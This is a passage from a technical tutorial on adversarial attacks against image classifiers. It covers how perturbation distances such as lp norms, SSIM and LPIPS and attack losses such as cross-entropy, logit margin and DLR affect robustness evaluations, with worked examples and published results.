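|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 4,722 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 |

On the small image, an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 also lets the attacker turn one pixel from black to white, which has an ℓ2 length of √3 ≈ 1.73. On the large image, 12.2 is enough to do that to a block of 7 by 7 pixels. The general relation is

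‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √n ‖δ‖_∞

so a model that withstands every ℓ2 change up to 1.74 on the small image also withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255. The reverse does not follow.

Image-processing papers often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(1 / RMS), where RMS = ‖δ‖_2 / √n

PSNR depends on the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which does not grow with the size of the image, so it can be compared across image sizes, unlike raw ℓ2. Changing every value by 8/255 gives 30.1 dB. A PSNR of 40 dB means an RMS change of 0.01, or an ℓ2 distance of 0.55 on the small image and 3.9 on the large one. Pulfer and colleagues set 40 dB as the target in their attacks on DINOv2. Their printed formula has 255² in place of 1, although their pixel values run from 0 to 1. With those values, the formula could never give less than 48 dB, so they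 presumably computed PSNR on the 0–255 scale.

The usual argument for ℓ∞, which goes back to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, is that digital devices round pixel values, so a change below the rounding threshold should not matter. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, since human viewers also respond to how many pixels change. The rounding argument also doesn't justify the budgets in use, such as 8/255, which is eight full steps of an 8-bit image.

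Goodfellow (2018) argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that a distance should put a noisy copy of an image closer to the original than an image of something else, and that ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 can all fail at this. In his example, a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 are 3.21 apart in ℓ2 and 19.9 apart in ℓ1. Noise that changes each of the 7's 784 pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ2 length of 8.4 and an ℓ1 length of 235, so both distances place the noisy 7 further from the original than the 9. ℓ∞ puts them in the right order, with the noisy 7 at 0.3 from the original and the 9 at 0.996. Goodfellow adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on other examples.

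### Distances modelled on human vision

None of these four distances depends on where in the image a change occurs or on what surrounds it, so shuffling the entries of δ leaves all four the same. Researchers have designed other distances to match human perception more closely.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches at the same position in two images. For patches a and b with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_ab,

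SSIM(a, b) = (2μ_a μ_b + C₁)(2σ_ab + C₂) / [ (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂) ]

where C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 keep the ratio stable for pixel values between 0 and 1. The index for the image is the average over patches. Identical images score 1, so an attack can use 1 − SSIM as its distance. Take a nearly flat patch with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05. Brightening all of it by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998, while raising and lowering pixels at random by 8/255 gives about 0.86. The two changes are the same size under all four pixel distances. In a strongly textured patch, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same random noise gives 0.99, which fits the everyday observation that texture hides noise.

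CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours. It converts each colour from red, green and blue into coordinates for lightness and hue, then combines the differences in lightness (ΔL), chroma or colourfulness (ΔC) and hue (ΔH):

ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H) ]

The scale factors S and the correction R depend on the colours being compared, because people distinguish some shades more finely than others. An attack computes ΔE at every pixel and combines the results into one number. Like the ℓp norms, this number does not account for the texture around each pixel.

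LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares what a neural network computes from the two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe the version without learned weights. A fixed network, such as the image classifier AlexNet, processes both images. At each location in each chosen layer, the procedure scales the list of channel activations to length one, and then divides each layer's values by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height. Joining all the results gives one long list φ(x), and the distance is

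d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖_2

The original LPIPS also weights the activations using human similarity judgements, but its inventors found that the unweighted version works well too. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly attack with a budget of 0.5. The distance cannot exceed √10, about 3.2, when it is computed from the activations after AlexNet's first five ReLU steps. These activations cannot be negative, so two scaled lists differ by at most √2 at any location.

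### How the distance limits the solver

After each step, projected gradient descent has to move the input to the nearest valid point within the budget. Under ℓ∞, this projection only requires clipping each value to within ε of its original and to between 0 and 1. Under ℓ1, it shrinks all the changes by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sum of their absolute values fits the budget. This sets small changes to exactly zero and keeps the perturbation sparse.

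Under ℓ2, the solver can meet the budget by shortening δ, but it must also keep the pixels in their valid range. Liang and colleagues note that the common method, clipping to the pixel range and then shortening, guarantees a feasible point but not the nearest one. Take the two-pixel classifier at (0.9, 0.1), where the margin is 0.6, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. A step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (0.6, −0.3), which is not a valid image. Clipping and then shortening gives a margin of −0.43, shortening and then clipping gives −0.25, and the exact projection gives −0.49, the lowest margin available within the budget. More steps would narrow these gaps, but an attack with few steps can be weaker without the exact projection.

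For most other distances, including ℓp norms with other values of p, the projection has no simple formula, though some have a purpose-built algorithm. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) measures how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, so a slight shift or rotation of the image counts as a small change. The paper introduces an iterative method for projecting under this distance.

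LPIPS is harder because the boundary of the permitted region depends on a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that use LPIPS, both for the budget-constrained problem.

Their Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) keeps the step-and-project pattern. Let g be the gradient of the margin and J the matrix of derivatives of φ, so that a small change δ has an LPIPS length of about ‖Jδ‖_2. The step of length η that lowers the margin most, to a first approximation, is

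δ = −η (JᵀJ)⁻¹ g / ‖(J⁺)ᵀ g‖_2

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. If φ returned the pixels unchanged, this would be the ordinary ℓ2 step against the gradient. In general, the inverse matrix steers the step towards changes that barely affect the features. Suppose a distance on the two-pixel images counts changes to the second pixel double. The gradient (3, 4) then becomes the direction (3, 1), and the nearest input on the boundary moves from (0.38, 0.34) to about (0.27, 0.42).

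For a 224×224 colour image, JᵀJ has over 22 billion entries. PPGD avoids building it by solving the equation approximately with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with a vector. The projection is also approximate. One version uses Newton's method to move the input repeatedly down the gradient of the LPIPS distance until that distance is within the budget, usually in two or three steps. Another uses bisection to find a point within the budget on the straight line back to the original input.

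The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the constraint with a penalty. With margin m and penalty weight λ, it minimises

m(x) + λ max(0, d(x, x_o) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the budget, so the attacker gains nothing by making the change smaller than the budget allows. LPA starts at λ = 0.01 and runs gradient descent five times, multiplying λ by ten after any run that ends outside the budget. It projects the result back into the budget only once, at the end, if it is still outside.

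The choice of solver made an enormous difference. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one classifier, which they had trained to resist LPIPS-bounded changes, on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.5:

| Attack | Accuracy with bisection | Accuracy with Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | 4.2% | 2.4% |

An evaluator who ran only PPGD with bisection would have reported a robust accuracy of 45.2% for a model whose true figure is at most 2.4%. The attacks also take a lot of computation. With 40 gradient steps per run and projection by bisection, each needs roughly a thousand queries per image, although some of these go to the smaller AlexNet. Ordinary projected gradient descent needs 80 queries for 40 steps.

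Colour distance leads to a similar solution. In 2020 Zhengyu Zhao, Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson published two attacks that minimise the CIEDE2000 colour difference without having to project onto a region of similar colours. The first replaces the ℓ2 distance in the Carlini–Wagner attack with the colour difference, which gives a penalised problem. The second needs no penalty weight because it alternates between lowering the task loss while the classifier is still right and lowering the colour difference once the classifier is wrong.

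Penalty methods, and general constrained solvers such as Liang and colleagues' PWCF, need only a distance with a usable gradient. SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS have one almost everywhere. The gradient of ℓ0 is zero wherever it exists, so ℓ0 attacks need another way to choose which values to change.

### Inputs that are not photographs

For many inputs human vision is beside the point. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, attack classifiers of particle-physics data, where the natural question is whether measurement error could have produced the change. They divide each change by the uncertainty σ_i of that measurement:

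η = (1/N) Σ_i ( (x_i − x_{o,i}) / σ_i )²

A value of 1 means the changes are about as large as the instrument's errors. The attack minimises η plus a weighted penalty on the classifier's score, and repeats this with all the uncertainties multiplied by a factor s. If a prediction flips only when s is far above 1, ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain it. The distance is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimates, and Flek and colleagues say that without reliable estimates, s gives only a relative score.

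An event camera records separate brightness changes, each with a position and a time. *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the change to a recording as the average distance from each altered event to the nearest original event. This average can be small even when some original events have no altered event nearby. An attack that moved every event onto a single original event would destroy the recording, but the measured distance would be zero. Adding the average distance from each original event to the nearest altered event would fix this.

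### What people notice

Researchers often justify a small budget by saying that people will not see the change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) looked at 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of those used them because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images that are close under an ℓp norm look alike to people. Participants frequently assigned two such images to different objects or digits. Earlier work had shown that images can look alike while being far apart under these norms, so Sharif and colleagues conclude that closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for looking similar. Sen and colleagues object that the study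 covered only ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and used tiny images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Participants also had to identify what the images showed, but people notice changes much smaller than those that would make them name a different object.

Their own experiment did not fix a norm or a budget in advance. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and increased a perturbation step by step until they could just tell the difference. Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks. If people judged by some pixel norm, every just-noticeable change to the same photograph would have the same size under that norm.

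In the macaw photograph, the median participant noticed noise from a gradient attack at an ℓ2 length of 1,049, on the 0–255 scale, but noticed an equal shift of every value only at 4,402. These lengths correspond to RMS changes of about 2 and 8.5 brightness levels per value. In the cat photograph, two perturbations each changed 288 red values by equal amounts, one at random places and the other around the eyes. The median participant noticed the first at 62 levels and the second at 37. No ℓp norm can explain this difference, because the two perturbations have the same size under every ℓp norm when their strength is equal. Sen and colleagues also rejected SSIM and a distance between deep-network features. The ℓ3 norm came closest to the human data, but it is not one of the norms with a simple projection. Three photographs are too few to rank the distances, but one clear mismatch is enough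 to refute the claim that a distance matches human perception exactly.

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to know whether LPIPS tracks visibility well enough to be useful. They showed participants an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three budgets each. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a baseline for the shares below. Each entry gives the budget, then the share of altered pairs that participants called different:

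| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2/255: 7% | 4/255: 11% | 8/255: 39% |
| ℓ2 | 2.4: 8% | 4.7: 12% | 9.4: 51% |
| Recolouring | 0.03: 14% | 0.06: 42% | 0.12: 75% |
| PPGD, LPIPS | 0.25: 7% | 0.5: 9% | 1: 25% |
| LPA, LPIPS | 0.25: 14% | 0.5: 27% | 1: 45% |

So people can see perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on photographs like these, even at a glance. Any threshold of visibility depends on how people view the images. Participants in Sen's study, who could switch back and forth between the images, noticed attack noise with an RMS of only about 2 levels.

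Across the attacks and budgets, the average AlexNet LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different. LPIPS computed with an untrained network still did better than ℓ2. The 0.94 correlation is between averages, so it shows that LPIPS ranks groups of altered images well, but it is much weaker evidence about any single image. An LPIPS budget also doesn't determine how visible an attack is. With the two LPIPS attacks at the same budget of 0.5, participants noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. Some of that gap may come from PPGD leaving part of its budget unused.

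*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tests attacks that make large changes to colour or texture. Participants chose between an adversarial image and an alternative, and a score of 0.5 would mean that they had no preference. Relaxing the ℓ∞ bound of an ordinary gradient attack to about 0.34 lowered its score from 0.497 to 0.332. Larger colour changes lowered the score only from 0.476 to 0.437, and larger texture changes from 0.433 to 0.406.

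### When an ℓp distance is still the right choice

These studies undermine the claim that an ℓp budget marks the limit of what people can see, but ℓp distances can still be useful for measuring robustness. Two laboratories that compute the ℓ∞ distance between the same two images get the same number, whereas LPIPS varies with the network, the layers and the weights. Most published results also use ℓp distances. Liang and colleagues noted in 2023 that RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, had leaderboards only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

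ℓp distances have an even greater advantage in proofs of robustness. A mixed-integer solver can represent an ℓ∞ budget as two linear limits on each pixel. For an LPIPS budget, it would have to encode the LPIPS network as well as the classifier, including LPIPS's nonlinear rescaling of activations.

Relying on one ℓp distance can mislead, because a model can resist attacks limited by that distance but few others. A classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but only 4.6% when the attack shifted pixels slightly out of place. The ranking of models can also change with the norm. Attacks that are similarly visible also differ in strength. When participants noticed 11% to 14% of the changes, ℓ∞ attacks succeeded on 44.3% of images, ℓ2 attacks on 59.0% and LPA on 76.5%, each against a model trained to resist that attack.

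A large ℓp budget can allow edits that change what the correct label is. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered 100 handwritten digits within ℓ0 and ℓ∞ bounds so that people would read a different digit while a model's prediction stayed the same. On the images where this worked, models trained to resist perturbations agreed with people less often than other models did. A robustness test that assumes the original label still applies would wrongly count predictions of the original digit as correct.

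LPIPS is itself vulnerable to attack because it is a neural network. If its features fail to respond to a visible change, an attacker can make that change with almost no increase in LPIPS distance, and PPGD's step formula favours the directions in which the features respond least. The risk is greater when the features come from the attacked classifier, because the permitted region then differs between models and the same budget no longer allows the same changes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use a fixed AlexNet for their comparisons.

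An evaluator comparing models, or checking an attack against a proof, should use ℓ∞ or ℓ2 and state the pixel scale and image size. An evaluator claiming that people would not notice the attack should show a sample of the altered images to people under realistic viewing conditions, because a low LPIPS value is supporting evidence at best.

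## Choosing the loss on the classifier's output

Both attack problems need a task loss. Attackers optimise a surrogate loss, a function of the classifier's output that is smoother than the error itself and should change steadily as the classifier approaches a mistake. The error is 0 when the classifier is right and 1 when it is wrong. In the two-pixel example, it is 0 wherever 3x₁ + 4x₂ is above 2.5 and 1 wherever it is below. Its gradient is zero on both sides, so the attacker can't use it to choose a direction to move in.

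A surrogate loss can fail even when the attacker optimises it well, because the classifier may still label the optimal input correctly. Its gradient may also vanish, or point towards a wrong class that the attacker cannot reach.

### Five losses and their gradients

Attack papers usually write the surrogate as a quantity to maximise, so the task loss L_c is its negative. In the table, y is the true class, r is the wrong class with the largest logit, s is the class with the third-largest logit, and t is a class the attacker chooses. ∇z_j is the input gradient of the logit z_j, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits.

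| Loss to maximise | Formula | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y) |
| Targeted cross-entropy | log p_t | Σ_{j≠t} p_j (∇z_t − ∇z_j) |
| Logit margin | z_r − z_y | ∇z_r − ∇z_y |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | (z_r − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | [ (z_y − z_s)∇z_r − (z_r − z_s)∇z_y − (z_y − z_r)∇z_s ] / (z_y − z_s)² |
| Probability margin | p_r − p_y | p_r∇z_r − p_y∇z_y + (p_y − p_r) Σ_k p_k∇z_k |

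The DLR gradient holds while the classifier is still right, when z_y is the largest logit.

Every gradient in the table is a weighted sum of logit gradients. The weights add up to zero because adding the same number to every logit changes none of the five losses, and checking this sum is a quick test of an implementation. The losses differ only in how they distribute the weights. Cross-entropy spreads the positive weight over all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, while the logit margin puts it all on the wrong class with the highest logit.

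*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, also introduced the DLR loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the probability margin as a loss for budget-constrained attacks. It also points out that adding cross-entropy to targeted cross-entropy aimed at r gives exactly the logit margin, because −log p_y + log p_r = z_r − z_y. The gradient of the probability margin combines the same two cross-entropy gradients, but with weights p_y and p_r.

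Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use a number κ to set where their logit margin is clamped. With κ = 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary, and with κ = 5, it continues until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 5.

### Whether a higher loss means a mistake

Suppose an attacker of a three-class classifier can reach two inputs within the budget. With the true class listed first, one has logits (0, −0.1, −0.1), so the classifier narrowly gets it right. The other has logits (0, 0.1, −5), so the classifier gets it wrong.

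| Loss to maximise | (0, −0.1, −0.1), right | (0, 0.1, −5), wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Targeted cross-entropy, aimed at the second class | −1.13 | −0.65 |
| Logit margin | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| DLR | −1 | 0.02 |
| Probability margin | −0.03 | 0.05 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the input that the classifier gets right over the one it gets wrong, and would report a failure. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, which is 0.36 for the correctly classified input and 0.47 for the misclassified one. The classifier still gets the first input right because the two wrong classes split the remaining probability equally, which gives them only 0.32 each.

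Cross-entropy determines whether a prediction is right only when it is low enough or high enough. Below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. Above log K, where K is the number of classes, the true class has less than 1/K, so another class must have more and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 with a thousand. With two classes the range disappears, so on the two-pixel classifier cross-entropy determines whether the prediction is right, just as the margin does.

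Targeted cross-entropy ranks the two inputs in the table correctly, but it can fail in the same way. With probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the second class scores −0.92 and the prediction is still correct. With probabilities of (0.33, 0.35, 0.32), it scores lower, at −1.05, although the classifier now predicts the second class. The logit margin, DLR and the probability margin avoid this because each is positive when the classifier is wrong and negative when it is right.

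Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, explain why cross-entropy works so well for training but misleads an attacker. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the classification error, since p_y is at most one half whenever the prediction is wrong. Lowering this bound in training therefore limits the error, but an attacker who raises it may leave the error at zero.

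They give an example that can be solved by hand. A linear classifier has logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), and the first class is the true one. The attack starts from (0, −1), where the logits are (1, 0, 0), with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 and no other limit on the inputs. Raising x₂ lowers the true class's logit, while changing x₁ raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's. The wrong classes start with equal probabilities, so their contributions to the x₁ component of the cross-entropy gradient cancel, and the gradient points in the direction of increasing x₂. Cross-entropy reaches its exact maximum within the budget at (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier still predicts the true class.

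A diagonal step of the same length reaches (0.57, −0.43). The logits there are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the attack succeeds, even though cross-entropy is lower (0.92) than at the failed input (0.97). The nearest misclassified input is about 0.71 from the start, but a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy does not find a misclassified input for any budget between 0.71 and 1.

The failure depends on the scale of the logits, even though that scale doesn't affect any prediction. Doubling all three logits moves the exact maximum of cross-entropy to about (0.48, −0.36), an input the classifier gets wrong.

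Robey and colleagues instead maximise z_j − z_y separately for each wrong class j and keep the result with the largest value, a method they call the Best Targeted Attack (BETA). They prove that if that value is positive, the resulting input is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists within the budget. The proof assumes exact maximisation, which gradient steps cannot guarantee.

### When the gradient vanishes

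The weights in the cross-entropy gradient are the probabilities of the wrong classes. If the classifier is very confident, these can be so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel classifier by 200 changes neither its predictions nor its minimal distortions. But at x₀ the margin rises from 1 to 200, and the probability of class B falls from 0.27 to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed probability and the cross-entropy gradient are both zero. An attack that starts at x₀ and follows this gradient never moves, and the evaluator records the image as robust. The gradient of the logit margin is (−600, −800), which is 200 times longer than before but points in the same direction. An attack that follows the margin gradient in steps of fixed length therefore behaves exactly as it did on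 the original classifier.

Rounding may change the computed gradient's direction well before the margin reaches 200. The weight on the true class's logit is p_y − 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to exactly 1 once a two-class margin exceeds about 17. The computed gradient can then lose its true-class term but keep the tiny wrong-class terms.

The gradient of the probability margin vanishes too. With two classes, it is 2p_A p_B times the gradient of the logit margin, a factor of 0.39 at the original scale and zero after the rescaling. Targeted cross-entropy is safer at the start of an attack. With B as the target, its gradient is p_A times that of the logit margin, and this factor approaches 1 as the classifier becomes more confident in A. The loss saturates only after the attack has succeeded and the classifier predicts B.

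Croce and Hein demonstrated saturation on a published CIFAR-10 classifier. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The division cannot change a prediction, so the apparent robustness that disappeared was due entirely to the attack's failure.

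Dividing the logits by a huge number doesn't fully solve the problem either. As the divisor grows, all the probabilities approach 1/K, and the cross-entropy gradient gives every wrong class the same weight, including classes the attack could never reach. Multiplying the logits instead moves nearly all the wrong-class probability to the strongest rival, and in exact arithmetic the gradient comes to point in the same direction as the logit margin's gradient. This is why doubling the logits helped in Robey and colleagues' example. Multiplying the logits brings cross-entropy closer to the true error, but it also makes the gradient vanish when the classifier is right.

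DLR doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (400, 200, 0) both give −0.5, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. The logit margin changes with scale, which matters most in the penalised problem, where logits 200 times larger need a penalty weight c 200 times smaller. Croce and Hein add that extreme rescaling could in principle hide even the logit margin's gradient.

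The denominator of DLR needs a third logit, so DLR is undefined for a two-class problem. Its targeted version needs a fourth:

Targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The extra logit prevents the gradient from being zero when the target is the third-ranked class. If the denominator were still z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, the ratio would stay at −1 for as long as the ranking held, so its gradient would be zero.

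### Which wrong class the attack pursues

An attack can also raise DLR by lowering the third logit, which brings the classifier no closer to a mistake. If the logits change from (5, 1, 0.9) to (5, 1, −3), DLR rises from −0.98 to −0.50, but the margin stays at 4. When the second and third logits are equal, the gradient of DLR with respect to the true class's logit is zero, so a step along the DLR gradient only separates the two wrong classes. Such near-ties are presumably more common when a classifier has to distinguish many similar classes.

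Even a loss with the right sign can lead the attack towards the wrong rival. Take again the linear classifier whose runner-up has a logit 1 below the true class and a boundary 0.2 away, while the third class is 2 below but has a boundary only 0.1 away. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, only the third class is within reach. If the directions towards the two boundaries are perpendicular, a single step of length 0.15 along each gradient gives these results:

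| Loss | Remaining gap to runner-up | Remaining gap to third class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.58 | −0.48 | success |
| Logit margin | 0.25 | 2.00 | failure |
| DLR | 0.66 | 4.68 | failure |
| Probability margin | 0.31 | 0.80 | failure |
| Logit margin aimed at the third class | 1.00 | −1.00 | success |

The failed attacks still fail with more steps within the budget. The untargeted logit margin is highest at the successful input, but gradient ascent starts towards the runner-up class and converges to a lower local maximum. DLR does worse because its gradient has a negative weight on the third class, so the step moves away from the only boundary the attack could reach. Cross-entropy succeeds because it gives some weight to every wrong class and the third class responds so strongly to the perturbation. Robey and colleagues showed that the input that maximizes cross-entropy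 can fail to fool the classifier, but the gradient of cross-entropy sometimes gives a better search direction than those of the other losses.

During an attack on a deep network, the strongest wrong class can also change from one step to the next. The gradient of the logit margin then changes abruptly, and the attack may lose the progress it made towards the previous class. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, raise a related objection to the untargeted margin, which considers only one wrong class at each step when another might have led to a larger error. Like Robey and colleagues, they target each class in turn.

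Attacking every wrong class takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues therefore rank the wrong classes by their probabilities on the clean image, attack only the top few, and stop at the first success. On CIFAR-10, attacking three classes gave 99.1% of the success rate of attacking all nine. On CIFAR-100, it gave 99.5% of the success rate of attacking all 99, in about 3% of the time. The useful target was nearly always among the top three in these tests, although the linear example shows how a ranking by probability could miss the nearest boundary.

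Once the attack targets each class separately, the choice of loss appears to matter much less. Robey and colleagues compared BETA, which uses the logit margin, with an attack that uses targeted DLR on nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Both attacks ran for 30 iterations, and their estimates of robust accuracy differed by at most 0.13 percentage points. BETA also came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on every model and ran about five times faster on average. The DLR attack was at least as strong as BETA on all nine models, so the result supports targeting each class more than using a particular loss.

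Optimising the margin can also go wrong when one of its two logits has a much larger gradient than the other, a problem called imbalanced gradients. If the gradient of z_y is ten times as large as that of z_r, the attack mostly lowers z_y, even when z_y soon levels off and z_r would have kept rising. The earlier Margin Decomposition attack addresses this by optimising one logit alone before switching to the full margin.

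In Xie and colleagues' tests, Margin Decomposition gave robust accuracies 0.8 to 1.2 points lower than PGD with the ordinary logit margin on nine of ten CIFAR-10 models, and 2.0 points lower on the tenth. The attack also reduces its step size as it runs, so the separate terms may not account for all of the improvement.

### How the losses compared in experiments

Carlini and Wagner made the first systematic comparison of objectives for targeted attacks that solve the penalised problem. They tried seven on 1,000 MNIST images, searching for a good penalty weight c in each case. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. These results are for the version of the attack that uses a change of variables to keep pixels valid. Softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), is a smooth alternative to clamping u at zero.

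| Objective, for target class t | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Clamped probability margin | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Softplus of probability margin | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Clamped 0.5 − p_t | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of p_t, rescaled | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| Clamped logit margin | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
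| Softplus of logit margin | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The short distances for the probability margin are misleading because they average only over the images on which the attack succeeded, which were presumably the easy ones. Among the objectives that always succeeded, the clamped logit margin found the closest adversarial examples. Cross-entropy, which most earlier work had used, needed changes about 25% larger for random targets.

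Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the shape of the softmax function. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They report average gradients of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A penalty weight large enough to start the attack is about half a million times too large near the boundary, where distance has almost no effect on the attack.

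This account fits the objectives built directly on probabilities but not cross-entropy, to which they also apply it. The gradient of targeted cross-entropy is close to its maximum when the classifier is confident in the true class. This is consistent with its 100% success rate, but its longer distances need another explanation. The softplus of the logit margin is the same loss restricted to the target and its strongest rival, and it did almost as well as the clamped version.

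*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reaches the same practical recommendation after testing the Carlini–Wagner attack on two small CIFAR-10 models. The attack succeeded on every image when its objective used the logits. The paper warns that objectives on softmax outputs or cross-entropy can vanish, because they vary exponentially while the logits vary roughly linearly.

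Croce and Hein compared losses for the budget-constrained problem on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With the best of their standard PGD settings, replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin lowered average robust accuracy from 54.8% to 50.4%, and replacing it with DLR lowered it to 50.5%. The logit margin and DLR differed more on individual models. Across all the optimisers they tried, the logit margin's estimate of robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher than DLR's, meaning a weaker attack, and never more than 5 points lower. For models trained against ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

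Gao and colleagues then used 20-step PGD to compare cross-entropy, the untargeted logit margin and the logit margin aimed at separate classes. Each entry is the percentage of test images on which the attack succeeded. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27 | 73.60 | 41.89 | 78.78 |
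| Logit margin, untargeted | 49.13 | 74.55 | 45.08 | 81.19 |
| Logit margin, class by class | 51.36 | 76.52 | 47.56 | 82.97 |

Targeting classes separately beat the untargeted margin loss by 1.8 to 2.5 points on every dataset. But taking 20 steps for each target also requires more computation, and extra runs with the other losses might have produced some of the same gain.

The same study tested whether rescaling the logits helps once the target is fixed. Attacks with the plain logit margin succeeded on 5,219 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5,172 for the probability margin and 5,078 for targeted DLR. DLR failed on 143 of the images where the plain margin succeeded, and succeeded on only 2 others. Saturation was evidently not a problem that needed DLR's rescaling on this model, which the researchers had trained to resist attacks.

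Two years later, Xie and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking with untargeted attacks. They ran PGD for 100 steps on 29 of the highest-ranked models in RobustBench. On all 29, the probability margin gave a robust accuracy 0.03 to 1.56 points below the lowest obtained with cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin. The gap was largest on ImageNet, averaging 1.22 points. On one ImageNet model, the estimated robust accuracy was 59.5% with cross-entropy, 59.8% with DLR, 59.3% with the logit margin and 58.0% with the probability margin.

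The probability margin went from one of the worst objectives in 2016 to the best in 2024, probably in large part because the attacked models differed. Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks, which tend to be very confident, whereas Xie and colleagues attacked models trained to resist attacks, whose probabilities are usually less extreme. Xie and colleagues' attack also used only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient did no harm as long as it was not exactly zero. The 2024 result may therefore not carry over to a model with saturated outputs.

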